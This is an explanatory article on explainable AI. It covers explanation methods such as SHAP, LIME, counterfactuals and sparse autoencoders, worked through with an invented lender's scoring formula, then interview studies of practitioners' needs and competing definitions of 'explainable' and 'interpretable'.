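# Explainable AI: inconsistent terminology and the different uses of explanations

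## What is explainable AI, and what kinds of explanation does it produce?

Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field and set of methods that aim to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. A bank might use such a method to find out why its software rejected a loan application, or a hospital to see which symptoms contributed to a suggested diagnosis. Writers in the field disagree about its vocabulary, especially "explainable" and "interpretable", but describing the methods does not require settling that dispute.

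### Trained models

Most AI systems in use today rely on a trained model, which is a mathematical function that takes in numbers (such as the pixels of a photograph or the entries on a loan application) and outputs one or more numbers, such as the probability that the photograph shows a dog or a credit score. The function contains adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, that a training procedure sets instead of a person. The procedure runs the function on many examples with known answers, measures the error in its outputs, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that error, repeating these steps many times. This gives engineers a function that does well on the examples and, if training goes as planned, on new cases, but no written account of why it works.

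The main difficulty in understanding an AI model is that it has so many parameters and that they work together. Secrecy matters less, since the people who own the model can print out every parameter. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, trace the opacity of deep neural networks, models built from many layers of simple connected units, to architectures with millions of learned parameters. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, call it extremely challenging to explain so many interacting variables to a layperson in a way that lets them reason about what the system will do. Even a model with a very simple structure can be too large to understand. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, argue that if hundreds or thousands of inputs contribute to a prediction, it is unreasonable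 to expect any user to understand why the model made it, even if they can see all the weights.

### Explanation in the expert systems

People wanted explanations from AI long before neural networks became common. The leading programs of the 1970s and 1980s were expert systems, which applied rules written by people. MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised physicians on infections, had about 500 rules. According to *What is an intelligent system?* (2020), its builders wrote them by hand with the help of medical experts. Scott, Clancey and colleagues print a translation of one in *Methods for Generating Explanations*: if the organism is gram-negative and coccus-shaped, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8 on MYCIN's scale of certainty) that it is Neisseria.

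Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018) recount in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* that builders of expert systems soon found they needed explanations for two separate reasons, to test the system during development and to win the trust of the people who would use it. In the expert system MYCIN, testing came first. Shortliffe added a command called RULE as a debugging aid, according to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter in Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe's 1984 book on the project. The command displayed the rule under consideration in LISP, the system's programming language. At the weekly research meetings, the team saw that an English version of the rule would partly justify the program's questions to a physician, so they wrote a translator.

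The MYCIN team later renamed the RULE command WHY and added a second command, HOW. For example, if MYCIN prompted a physician to enter whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital, the physician could type WHY to see the rule being applied, the conditions already established and the conclusion the answer would help to reach. Typing WHY again showed the next goal up the chain, and HOW showed the evidence for a condition further down. Years later, the team surveyed 200 physicians, who rated good explanations as the most important requirement for an acceptable consultation program.

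The explanations were easy to produce because the program itself consisted of rules, but they were not always useful. Preece and colleagues note that the traces were often complex and hard for developers to read, and largely unintelligible to end users, because human specialists did not recognise the reasoning as similar to their own. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) describes how MYCIN could display a rule's conditions but had no information about why the rule was correct. A neural network's intermediate steps are long lists of numbers rather than rules, so researchers have had to find other things to show people.

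### Models that a person can follow

One way to avoid the problem is to use a model designed to be simple enough for a person to follow its decision rule, such as a short decision tree, a brief list of rules, or a formula with a few weights. Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that for these inherently interpretable models, "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself".

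Take an invented lender that scores loan applications like this:

score = 2 × income (in £10,000s) − 3 × missed payments + 1 × years at current address

The lender approves any application that scores 3 or more. The average applicant earns £30,000, has missed one payment and has lived at the same address for two years, which gives 6 − 3 + 2 = 5. Another applicant earns £25,000, has missed two payments and moved in a year ago. That gives 5 − 6 + 1 = 0, so the lender refuses. Anyone can check the decision with simple arithmetic and work out what the lender would do with any other application.

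The formula is a global explanation because it covers the model's behaviour as a whole. A local explanation covers one output, such as this refusal. The lender can derive every local explanation from the global one, but this is not possible when the model is a large network. In *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) prefer interpretable models wherever feasible, but point out that nobody knows how to build them for many modern systems, including language models. The alternative is post-hoc explanation, which people produce after training for a model that was not built to be understood directly. The remaining kinds of explanation are all post-hoc. The lender's formula does not need them, but its workings are visible, so it can be used to show what some of them compute.

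### Feature attribution

A feature attribution method takes a model and one input, and scores each part of that input (each "feature") by how much it contributed to the output. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, stress that every additive method measures contributions against some reference, whether or not the user sees it, and that most divide the difference between the actual prediction and the prediction for the reference among the features.

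For the lender, let the reference be the average applicant. The gap to account for is 0 − 5 = −5. In a formula like this one, where each input simply adds its share, the attribution for an input is its weight times its distance from the average:

| Input | Average | Applicant | Calculation | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (£10,000s) | 3 | 2.5 | 2 × (2.5 − 3) | −1 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 2 | −3 × (2 − 1) | −3 |
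| Years at address | 2 | 1 | 1 × (1 − 2) | −1 |

The three attributions sum to −5, as they should. The extra missed payment accounts for three of the five points that separate this applicant from the average one.

The attributions depend on the reference input. Many implementations use an input of all zeros, which here would give +5 for income, −6 for missed payments and +1 for the address. Income would then be the largest factor in the applicant's favour, whereas before it counted against them. Neither set of attributions is wrong, because an income of £25,000 is below average but well above zero.

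Lundberg and Lee's SHAP method extends this arithmetic to models that do not simply add up their inputs' effects. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for splitting a team's winnings among its players. SHAP starts from the average prediction, as if nothing were known about the applicant. It then reveals the inputs one at a time and records how much the prediction changes at each step. The order can affect these changes, so SHAP averages each input's changes over every possible order.

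Suppose the lender also deducted 2 points from anyone who both earned less than £30,000 and had missed more than one payment. When the average applicant's values stand in for hidden inputs, the deduction appears only after both income and missed payments are revealed, and whichever is revealed second receives the whole deduction. Each comes second in half of the orders, so each receives −1 of the −2. Lundberg and Lee prove that only one way of dividing the credit satisfies three conditions: the attributions add up to the actual output, a missing input receives zero, and an input's attribution does not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before. The exact calculation runs over every subset of the inputs, of which there are 8 for the lender and more than a billion for a model with 30 inputs, so in practice software estimates the values.

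LIME, from Ribeiro and colleagues, explains a single prediction without using the model's internal workings. It makes many altered copies of the input, for instance by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of a photograph, and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a simple formula with a few weights to the results, giving more importance to copies that are closer to the original. Those weights are the explanation. In the paper's example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The formula only has to match the model for inputs similar to this patient's, so it may be quite different for another patient.

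### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation also starts from a model and one input, but it returns a similar input that would have produced a different output. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a person who learns that a bank refused them a loan because their income was £30,000, and that it would have offered one if their income had been £45,000. A program finds the similar input by searching for the smallest change that would alter the output. This requires running the model many times, but not understanding how it works internally.

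The refused applicant scored 0 and needs 3. With one fewer missed payment, the score would be 5 − 3 + 1 = 3 and the lender would approve. With £15,000 more income, £40,000 in all, it would be 8 − 6 + 1 = 3. Other changes would also work, such as three more years at the same address. Wachter and colleagues expect a decision to have several counterfactuals, and suggest that a varied set may help a person more than the single closest one. Which one is closest depends on how distance is measured. The scoring formula doesn't determine whether one missed payment is a smaller change than £15,000 a year, so whoever designs the search has to choose a scale.

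The attributions and the counterfactuals are both correct, but they answer different questions. The attributions of −1, −3 and −1 explain why this applicant scored lower than the average one, and they do not depend on the pass mark. If the lender lowered the pass mark from 3 to 1, the attributions would stay the same, while the counterfactual for income would shrink from £15,000 to £5,000. Using a row of zeros as the reference point instead of the average applicant would change the attributions but not the counterfactuals. Someone who took the attributions as advice could easily go wrong, because raising income to the average would add back only the one point attributed to it, and the applicant would still be refused.

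### Training examples

Explanations can also point to the training data. These methods take the model, one of its outputs and the training set, and return a short list of training examples. In the simpler version, these are the examples most similar to the input being explained. Preece and colleagues show a traffic camera image that a model classified as congested, placed between two training images that the model rates as slightly less and slightly more likely to show congestion.

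The more ambitious version looks for influential training examples. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) describes this as finding the data point in the training set that most affected the model's output for a given case. If the lender had fitted its three weights to past loans, that data point might be a borrower who missed two payments and never repaid, and whose record pushed the weight on missed payments towards −3. Influential examples need not resemble the case, because an unusual record can shift the weights applied to everyone.

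The direct way to measure a training example's influence on a prediction is to delete the example, retrain the model and see how the prediction changes. Doing this for every example is computationally infeasible for most models, as *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains, so researchers use influence functions, a tool from statistics. These estimate, without retraining, how the model's parameters, and therefore its prediction, would change if one training example were given very slightly more weight. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites recent approximations that scale to large language models.

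### The model's internals

As a network processes an input, each layer computes intermediate numbers called activations. Researchers use another group of methods to try to identify concepts in these activations that a person can name. Reading single activations is rarely enough, because networks seem to store more concepts than they have activations, with each concept spread across many of them.

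The sparse autoencoder is one tool for pulling them apart. It is a second, smaller-purpose network that takes in a list of activations and rebuilds it from a much larger set of "features", as *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) sets out, under a penalty that keeps almost all of those features at zero for any given input. Each feature has a fixed direction, which is to say a fixed pattern of activations, and the rebuilt list is a sum:

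activations ≈ constant + (strength of feature 1 × direction 1) + (strength of feature 2 × direction 2) + …

(In a feature attribution, a "feature" is a part of the input. Here it is a pattern inside the model.)

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied this to Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, training autoencoders with up to 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token (a word or piece of a word). The features have no labels, so to find out what a feature stands for, the researchers looked at the texts that activated it most strongly. For one feature, these were passages about the Golden Gate Bridge. That feature also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. The researchers then changed the strength of features by hand and checked whether the model's output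 changed to match the label. The list of features active on one token is a local explanation. The whole collection is a step towards a global explanation, though the researchers say it is incomplete.

### Chain of thought and faithfulness

Language models can produce explanations in ordinary prose by writing out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer a question. Moshkovitz and colleagues count this among the post-hoc methods, where "post-hoc" means after the model is trained, not after it answers. Chain of thought is the easiest kind of explanation to read. Unlike the other kinds, it comes from the model itself, which generates it word by word, just as it generates the answer. SHAP, for example, is a calculation that someone runs on a model from outside. Nothing in the way a model generates a chain of thought guarantees that the text mentions everything that affected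 the answer.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model does. Moshkovitz and colleagues consider it necessary in most cases but not sufficient, since an explanation can be accurate and still too coarse to be informative. An explanation can also be faithful for some inputs and not for others. For LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues require only local faithfulness, which means the explanation matches the model on cases close to the one being explained. They concede that this may be impossible where the model's behaviour is too irregular for a simple formula to approximate.

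An explanation can also sound sensible without being faithful. Suppose the refused applicant received attributions of −3 for income, −1 for missed payments and −1 for the address. These add up to −5, and many people would find it natural that a lender cared most about income. But the attributions are wrong, because removing one missed payment, which brings the applicant level with the average, raises the score by 3, not by 1 as they imply. Anyone can check this on paper using the lender's formula. A network with millions of parameters has no readable formula to compare against, so researchers have to test its explanations indirectly, for example by altering the input and seeing whether the output changes as the explanation implies.

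## What did interviews with the people who want explanations find?

Around 2020, several groups of researchers began asking the people who build and use AI systems what they wanted explanations for. *What Do People Really Want When They Say They Want "Explainable AI?"* (Brennen, 2020) reported on nine months of this work, with 40 interviews and 2 focus groups. Brennen worked at In-Q-Tel, the venture capital arm of the US intelligence agencies, which had published an introduction to explainable AI a year earlier. The excerpts in GovFresh's *In-Q-Tel explains explainable artificial intelligence* (2019) describe explainability largely as understanding systems well enough to trust the decisions they inform, but the interviews gave a more varied picture.

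Brennen's two main conclusions were that a lack of consistent terms was holding back discussion of explainable AI, and that the people who asked for explanations wanted them for several distinct uses, including debugging models, understanding bias and building trust. Brennen also claimed that these uses involve different kinds of user, that they will probably need different explanation strategies (choices of what to explain, how and to whom), and that existing tools serve some of them better than others.

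Interviews are better evidence for some of these claims than for others. They are good evidence that people want explanations for different purposes, because people know what they want an explanation for. The claim that each purpose needs its own strategy is a prediction, and Brennen words it as one. Interviews are weaker evidence of how well the tools work, because that depends partly on the tools themselves, and someone can be satisfied with an explanation that is wrong. Other researchers have since asked other people similar questions, so Brennen's conclusions can be checked against their findings.

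### Who took part in the other studies

Two more interview studies came out within a few months of Brennen's. Bhatt and colleagues spoke to about 50 people at about 30 organisations. Around 20 were data scientists (people who build and test models) whose teams did not use explanation tools. The interviewers asked them about their difficulties with models and then whether explainability would help, which is an easy question to say yes to. The other 30 or so described how their organisations already used explanations. Most of these organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for the field. The second group's answers deserve more weight because they describe what organisations had done rather than what they hoped to do.

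Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 practitioners at 20 companies in fields such as banking, healthcare and social media. They invited people who had dealt with interpretability problems or had to communicate a model's results, and asked them to suggest more participants.

The later interview studies are smaller. Habiba, Habib and colleagues (2024), in *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?*, interviewed 14 practitioners at 11 companies, nine of them German. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 people between December 2023 and September 2024, all of whom work on software that processes text or speech. Moshkovitz and colleagues instead gave 34 researchers and practitioners a mostly multiple-choice questionnaire about a recent project in which they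 had used an explanation method.

| Study | Size | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| Brennen | 40 interviews, 2 focus groups | People in government and industry |
| Bhatt and colleagues, non-users | About 20 interviews | Data scientists in technology and finance |
| Bhatt and colleagues, users | About 30 interviews | About half scientists or engineers, a third executives, the rest professors |
| Hong and colleagues | 22 interviews | 17 data scientists or machine learning engineers, 2 software engineers, 2 product managers, 1 user experience researcher |
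| Habiba and colleagues | 14 interviews | 9 people at suppliers of AI systems, 4 in the car industry, 1 at a policymaking agency |
| Dhaini and colleagues | 15 interviews | 10 people in industry, 5 at universities |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 34 questionnaires | 24 people in academia, 6 in industry, 4 elsewhere or unspecified |

The description of Brennen's participants comes from Habiba and colleagues, who summarise the earlier study.

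### Do they use the same words?

Brennen's finding about terminology has held up. Dhaini and colleagues asked each interviewee to define "explainability" and "interpretability" and to say how they differ. Seven of the 15 said the two words were interchangeable. Even so, ten of the 15 connected explainability with the reasons for a model's output, and ten connected interpretability with the model's inner workings.

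The practitioners used simpler and more consistent terms than the researchers. The comparison covers only 15 people, so another sample could easily give a different result. (Dhaini and colleagues count nine practitioners and six researchers in one passage, and ten and five in another.) Another study offers a little support. Before interviewing 15 practitioners for *Industry Practitioners' Perspectives on AI Model Quality*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) took a list of model qualities from the research literature and changed "interpretability" to "explainability" because people in industry used that word.

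Habiba and colleagues found a different sort of variation, with interviewees defining explainability by what they needed it for in their jobs. A data scientist described it partly as a debugging tool, a system architect in the car industry mentioned avoiding bias against people, and a data manager mentioned establishing trust. If that is common, then Brennen's two findings are closely connected, and a shared glossary would remove only some of the confusion, because two colleagues could agree on the dictionary meaning of "explainable" and still expect different things from an explainable model.

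### What do they want explanations for?

Every study found several purposes for explanations, including debugging and trust. The data scientists interviewed by Bhatt and colleagues wanted to know why a model did badly on certain inputs and which inputs they could drop without loss. They also wanted help after deployment, when the data a model receives can drift from its training data. One organisation could already measure each input's drift but wanted to compare it with the input's importance to the model, since drift in an input the model hardly uses does little harm.

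In the questionnaire from Moshkovitz and colleagues, where people could choose more than one goal, 58.8% chose enhancing trust, 58.8% chose understanding patterns in data, and 52.9% chose debugging and improving the model. Understanding patterns in data is not among the examples Brennen gives. People with this goal use the model to learn about something other than the model itself. One of Hong and colleagues' interviewees had built a model that predicted which users would return to a social media service. The company cared less about the accuracy of the predictions than about the factors associated with staying. Another interviewee, who worked on oil pumps, wanted to know why a model predicted that a pump would fail, both to justify the cost of stopping it and to prevent the next failure.

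An engineer debugging a model needs to know what it does, including its mistakes. A company that wants to learn why its users leave also needs the model's patterns to be true of those users. If the model has learned a spurious correlation, a faithful explanation helps the engineer find the mistake but misleads the company about why users leave.

The studies' findings differ most on regulation. Only 8.8% of Moshkovitz and colleagues' respondents, or three people, gave compliance as a goal. Hong and colleagues report that a very large proportion of their participants named it as one of the main reasons for needing interpretability, and four of Habiba and colleagues' 14 interviewees called explainability a legal or regulatory requirement. In the financial organisations that Bhatt and colleagues studied, every model had to pass an internal audit before deployment, and staff saw explanations as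 a way to check that a model was sound. The findings probably differ because the studies chose different participants. Hong and colleagues spoke to several people at banks, while about 70% of Moshkovitz and colleagues' respondents worked in academia, where few projects are audited, so the 8.8% is weak evidence of how much regulated companies need explanations.

Understanding bias, which Brennen lists alongside debugging and trust, rarely appears as a separate purpose in the other studies. Moshkovitz and colleagues did not offer it as an option, and Dhaini and colleagues do not include it in their list of motives. Habiba and colleagues found just one person who defined explainability in terms of safety and bias, although others mentioned unbiased systems when asked why explanations were necessary. In Hong and colleagues' interviews, bias comes up mainly in connection with the law. A data engineer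 at a bank, for example, described having to convince a risk officer that a planned model would not cause bias. Practitioners may treat bias as one more thing for an audit to check. It is also possible that the people who worry most about bias do not build models, in which case these samples would miss them.

### Who receives the explanations?

People's stated reasons for wanting explanations can differ considerably from how they use them. Bhatt and colleagues found that engineers and data scientists were by far the most common users of explanations, which they used to check and debug models before release. Organisations seldom showed explanations to the people affected by a model's outputs. Engineers were the audience in five of the eight deployments the paper lists as examples, and loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators were the audience in the other three.

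Several practical obstacles kept the explanations inside these organisations. Most of the organisations judged explanations against the views of human specialists, and the methods often produced explanations that did not match those views, sometimes because the model had picked up a spurious correlation. Such a mismatch may help an engineer find a fault, but few companies would want to send that explanation to a customer. Some methods were too slow to run while a customer waited. Explanations can also reveal private information about the training data.

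One insurer wanted to tell drivers how it had priced people like them. It planned to find the past drivers who had most influenced each prediction, but the calculation took too long. When the company let it run anyway, the influential drivers were often outliers whose unusual records affected every prediction, so a customer who asked about similar drivers would have seen some who were very different.

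Better methods could solve these problems, but not the conflict that nine of Habiba and colleagues' 14 interviewees saw between explaining a system and protecting its security or its users' privacy. One gave the example of a model that detects fraudulent car insurance claims. A detailed account of why the model flagged a claim would help an honest customer contest the decision, but it would also help a dishonest one write a more convincing claim next time, and a more faithful explanation would make this problem worse.

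By 2024 practice had not changed much, at least among the companies Habiba and colleagues studied. Data scientists there used SHAP and LIME for technical colleagues and for legal staff, but had no standard method for end users. Of Moshkovitz and colleagues' respondents, 61.8% had meant their explanations for machine learning researchers and practitioners, 50% for specialists in other fields, and 29.4% for non-experts. (Again, people could choose more than one.)

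Researchers use the term "end user" in different ways. Hong and colleagues usually use it for a professional who works with a model's output, such as a physician or a bank representative, and who is often at the same company as the people who built the model. Habiba and colleagues use it more loosely, for clients, business teams and members of the public. Bhatt and colleagues define an end user as someone who consumes a model's output or makes a decision based on it, but elsewhere use the term for the people whom the model affects. A loan officer and a loan applicant could therefore both count as end users, although the loan officer is much more likely to receive an explanation. A company that reports explaining its model to end users could mean either group.

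### Persuading colleagues

Hong and colleagues' main contribution is to show how much of the work of explanation takes place between people, whereas the research literature usually describes one person and one model. Nearly all of their participants talked about needing to trust a model, but many said that persuading others to trust it often took priority. One participant, who had spent nearly a decade building models at large companies, had gradually won over the internal audit, legal and fair lending teams by giving them plots and other material to take to their own superiors. In return, his team got more freedom to choose which kinds of model it used and had less monitoring to do.

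This work can start before there is a model to explain. In heavily regulated industries, some model builders start by writing a document with auditors that explains what each input means and why using it does not risk breaking the law. Others ask business staff which inputs they would expect to matter. None of this requires SHAP or any other method from the previous section, so interviews only about methods would have missed it.

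*The Stakeholder Playbook for Explaining AI Systems*, which also draws on interviews, supports the point. Some of its interviewees wanted to understand a system so that they could explain it to somebody else. They wanted to know how the system fails and misleads people as well as how it works. Many had several roles at once, which makes it difficult to assign each person a single need. Only about half said that they always needed better explanations, which counts against studies that assume everyone does.

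An explanation meant to reassure people or satisfy executives can serve that purpose even if it is unfaithful to the model. A few of Hong and colleagues' participants suggested that merely having an explanation could reassure people, because it showed that the team had been diligent. A design manager worried that confidence could spread through an organisation by social pressure, as each team built on work that other teams already seemed to trust. Bhatt and colleagues similarly heard that explainability sometimes became a box for executives to tick.

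This also makes "building trust" hard to interpret as a purpose when it appears in a survey. An engineer who wants grounds for trusting a model will welcome an explanation that reveals a serious fault, but one who wants other people to trust the model may not. Dhaini and colleagues classed the motives of 13 of their 15 interviewees at least partly as justification, which covers users' trust, stakeholders' acceptance and legal compliance. This category does not separate people who want to find out whether a model deserves trust from people who have already decided that it does.

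### Do different uses need different explanations?

The cases in Hong and colleagues' study give Brennen's prediction some support. A data scientist who worked with hospitals found that listing the ten inputs that mattered most to a prediction did not help doctors. The doctors wanted the prediction to come with the five things they always looked at, and wanted to know which aspects of a patient's condition they could do something about. It took many discussions to settle on the right set. Feature attribution methods produce ranked lists of inputs, which may suit an engineer who is checking the model.

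At a bank, the staff who met customers wanted explanations they could act on. They had an interest in granting loans, so when the model refused one, they looked for a counterfactual, a change that would turn the refusal into an approval. Another participant worked with a model that used students' grades and test scores. She dealt with users' doubts by constraining the model so that a higher grade or score could never count against anyone, which she could then promise to the users. This promise is a simple global statement about the model, and users could benefit from it without studying any individual prediction.

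These examples show that one kind of explanation did not suit everybody, but not that each purpose has its own best kind, because nobody gave the same people several kinds of explanation and compared the results. The bank staff and the doctors also differed in training, in the time they had and in what they could change, so purpose may not explain why different explanations suited them. Habiba and colleagues' interviewees said they chose an approach case by case, and seven of the 14 complained that there was no standard one.

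### Are they satisfied with the tools?

Dhaini and colleagues asked their interviewees whether the explanation methods they used were sufficient for their goals, and 11 of the 15 said no. Moshkovitz and colleagues asked their respondents how much the methods had helped them achieve their goals, and the answers were much more positive. 'Significantly' was the answer from 44.1%, and 32.4% said 'moderately'. Only one person said the methods had not helped at all.

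These results conflict less than they seem to, because a method can help and still be insufficient. The samples also differ, and Moshkovitz and colleagues note that people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to fill in the questionnaire. They add that some practitioners in earlier research were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

Their own survey gives another reason for caution. When asked how they had checked whether their explanations were correct, 23.5% of respondents said they had not, and most of them expected the explanations to be correct because they matched what they already believed. As the lender example in the previous section showed, a wrong explanation can match people's expectations very well. And 44.1% of respondents said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality, so they are not well placed to know whether an explanation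 they report as helpful really was.

Interviewees' complaints were more specific than their praise, and they recurred across studies. A data scientist in finance told Hong and colleagues that LIME was "highly volatile", giving very different results from one run to the next. LIME randomly alters the input, so some variation between runs is expected. An organisation in Bhatt and colleagues' study, which also worked with financial institutions, found that LIME's explanations often went against human intuition. Both preferred SHAP, although the data scientist warned that it also produces only an estimate. SHAP and LIME were still the two methods that Dhaini and colleagues' interviewees used most, with eight people naming SHAP and seven naming LIME.

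Convenience may be part of the reason. More than half of Moshkovitz and colleagues' respondents chose their method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and nearly half because it was popular. Fewer than a third cited rigorous research behind it. A method's popularity is therefore weak evidence that it suits its users' purposes.

The other common complaint is that models are hard to explain to people without a technical background. Ten of Habiba and colleagues' 14 interviewees mentioned this, making it the most common difficulty they reported. In Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey, 44.1% had found it hard to understand the results or explain them to end users. This fits Brennen's claim that tools serve some uses better than others, since the explanations seem to work best for people who resemble the tools' designers. But the people who reported these problems were mostly technical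 staff describing other people's difficulties.

### Who is missing?

Only Brennen's study set out to interview people as members of the public whose loan, job application or medical treatment depended on a model, but its participants came from government and industry. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that most of their participants were data scientists and that they did not hear from every role they describe. None of their participants worked on government uses such as predictive policing, where an affected person may have little choice about dealing with the system. A 2022 study by Lakkaraju and others, summarised by Habiba and colleagues, came closest to covering outside users. Its participants, who were doctors, other healthcare professionals and policymakers but not patients, strongly preferred explanations in the form of a conversation.

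Most of the researchers also chose people with an existing interest in the subject. Dhaini and colleagues required experience with explainability and contacted 94 people, of whom 14 agreed to an interview (a fifteenth participant came through a referral). People who think explanations aren't useful probably don't answer such invitations. Wang and colleagues avoided some of this bias by asking practitioners to rate nine qualities, including explainability, correctness, efficiency and privacy. The practitioners' priorities depended on the application. For systems that must respond in real time, for instance, they put efficiency ahead of correctness.

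Even if Dhaini and colleagues had drawn their 15 interviewees at random from everyone in the field, finding 11 dissatisfied would give a 95% confidence interval of about 45% to 92% for the share of the field that is dissatisfied. Samples this small can't show whether differences of ten or twenty percentage points between these studies are real.

Small samples are much better at discovering that a need exists. If one in five practitioners has a certain concern, the chance that 15 randomly chosen practitioners all lack it is 0.8^15, or about 3.5%, so interviews with this many people will probably reveal it. Dhaini and colleagues stopped when further interviews were producing no new themes, which is a reasonable sign that they had heard most of the common concerns of people like their interviewees. But other groups may have different concerns, and even a hundred more interviews with data scientists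 might not reveal what a refused applicant wants to know.

There is also little evidence on large language models. Many of the projects in Dhaini and colleagues' study were classification tasks, such as detecting hate speech, where a model chooses from a short list of labels and a method like SHAP can score each word of the input. Their interviewees said it was infeasible to apply the usual methods to models as large as those behind ChatGPT. In Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey, eight people (23.5%) had used explanations based on language models.

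Refused loan applicants appear in these studies only through other people's accounts. One of Hong and colleagues' interviewees in finance said that when the model turned down a loan, the sales representatives were often more curious about the reason than the customers were. That may be true, or customers may have learned not to expect an answer or asked someone else. A data scientist at the bank could not easily tell which.

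## Why do "explainable" and "interpretable" have no agreed meaning?

Some practitioners in the interview studies treated "explainable" and "interpretable" as synonyms, while others distinguished between them. The research literature does not settle the question, because it contains at least half a dozen accounts of the two terms, and a few of them contradict each other.

The invented lender from the opening section uses a formula that scores applications on income, missed payments and years at the current address. One refused applicant scored five points less than the average applicant, and feature attribution gave −1 for income, −3 for missed payments and −1 for the address. Definitions differ on whether the formula counts as interpretable and which word fits the attributions.

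### The competing definitions

Many writers use the two words as synonyms. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, found this particularly in surveys and applied work, but chose sources to show the range of views and so cannot tell how common each one is. For writers who use the words this way, the formula and the attributions both make the lender explainable, or equivalently, interpretable.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, started from a dictionary and defined interpretability as the "ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". The words "to a human" make interpretability depend on a person, so researchers have to test people to find out whether a system has it. In one test they propose, a person sees an explanation and an input and has to predict the model's output. Someone with the lender's formula could do this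 for any application, but someone with only the three attributions would struggle unless they guessed that the lender adds up its inputs and worked backwards to the weights. If the task were instead to say what put this applicant furthest behind the average one, a person could read the answer directly from the attributions but would need a few lines of working to get it from the formula.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, distinguishes the two words in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). An interpretable model is one that people can follow as it stands, while explanation means building a second model afterwards to account for one they cannot follow. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same distinction. On this view the lender's formula is interpretable and not a black box,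 even though the attributions are the sort of thing people produce to explain one.

Afroogh and colleagues go further and argue that the second model must be either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. If it matched the original completely, they reason, the original would no longer be a black box and nobody would need the explanation. This argument is persuasive for explanations meant to stand in for the whole model, but much less so for local ones. Anyone who can run a lender's model can check whether "With one fewer missed payment, the lender would have approved you" is true, even if the model is a network with a billion parameters. Their definition of explainable AI covers substitute models and scores for the importance of inputs, so it excludes counterfactuals like this one. A good part of the paper's case against the field therefore depends on accepting that definition.

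Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) draws the boundary differently. As Preece and colleagues summarise it, Lipton divides interpretability into transparency, where the explanation is in terms of a model's inner workings, and post-hoc approaches, which derive an explanation after the fact, for instance from similar training examples. Running LIME, a post-hoc method, on a neural network is therefore interpretability work in Lipton's terms, but Rudin wants people to stop doing it when the stakes are high.

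Preece and colleagues adjust Lipton's boundary by classing a method as transparency-based if it draws on the model's inner state, even where Lipton would call part of it post-hoc. If the lender multiplies its weights by the applicant's distance from the average, the attributions are transparency-based. If someone else gets the same three numbers from SHAP, by running the model many times without looking inside it, the attributions are post-hoc, although the applicant could not tell the difference.

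Another approach ties each word to a question. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) associates interpretability with understanding how a model made a decision and explainability with understanding why. On this view, the formula provides interpretability because it shows how the lender decides, and the attributions provide explainability because they give part of the reason why this applicant scored so low. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), an excerpt from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) AI Risk Management Framework, reverses the two, using explainability for "how" and interpretability for "why". A company that labelled its documents by one scheme would have to swap every label for an auditor who used the other.

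The *XAI Handbook* (Palacio and others, 2021) separates what a method does from how a person interprets the result. Dembinsky and colleagues, who adopt its terms, define the explanandum as the thing to be explained, such as the lender's refusal. They define the explanation as the process, here multiplying weights by distances, and the explanans as its output, here the three attributions. Interpretation is the meaning that a person then gives to the explanans. An applicant who sees the −1 for income and concludes that an average salary would have secured the loan has misinterpreted a correct explanans.

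These distinctions are useful when an explanation looks wrong. If a heat map for a photograph of a dog highlights the grass, the model may be relying on the grass, or the method that produced the map may be faulty. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that a person looking at the map cannot tell which. A researcher who uses "explanation" for both the method and the map will find it harder to state this problem.

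Zhong's own definitions are close to the Handbook's. Interpretability is the degree to which an observer can get a meaningful understanding from something, and explainability is the capacity to construct and communicate an account meant to make an event understandable. Interpretation therefore happens at least twice, when an analyst interprets the model before explaining it and when the recipient interprets the explanation.

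Zhong also found that authors disagree about which property implies the other. Some hold that a model with visible workings is explainable by default. Others hold that every explainable model is interpretable but that some interpretable models do not yield valid explanations, often because these authors expect an explanation to give causes. The lender's formula shows why someone might take the second view. Every part of it can be inspected, but, like MYCIN's rules, it does not include the reasons behind it. It does not show why a missed payment should take off 3 points, or whether staying at one address makes anybody more likely to repay.

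The table sets the main definitions side by side.

| Who holds it | Meaning of the terms | The lender's formula | The three attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many surveys and applied papers | Two words for one idea | Explainable and interpretable | The same |
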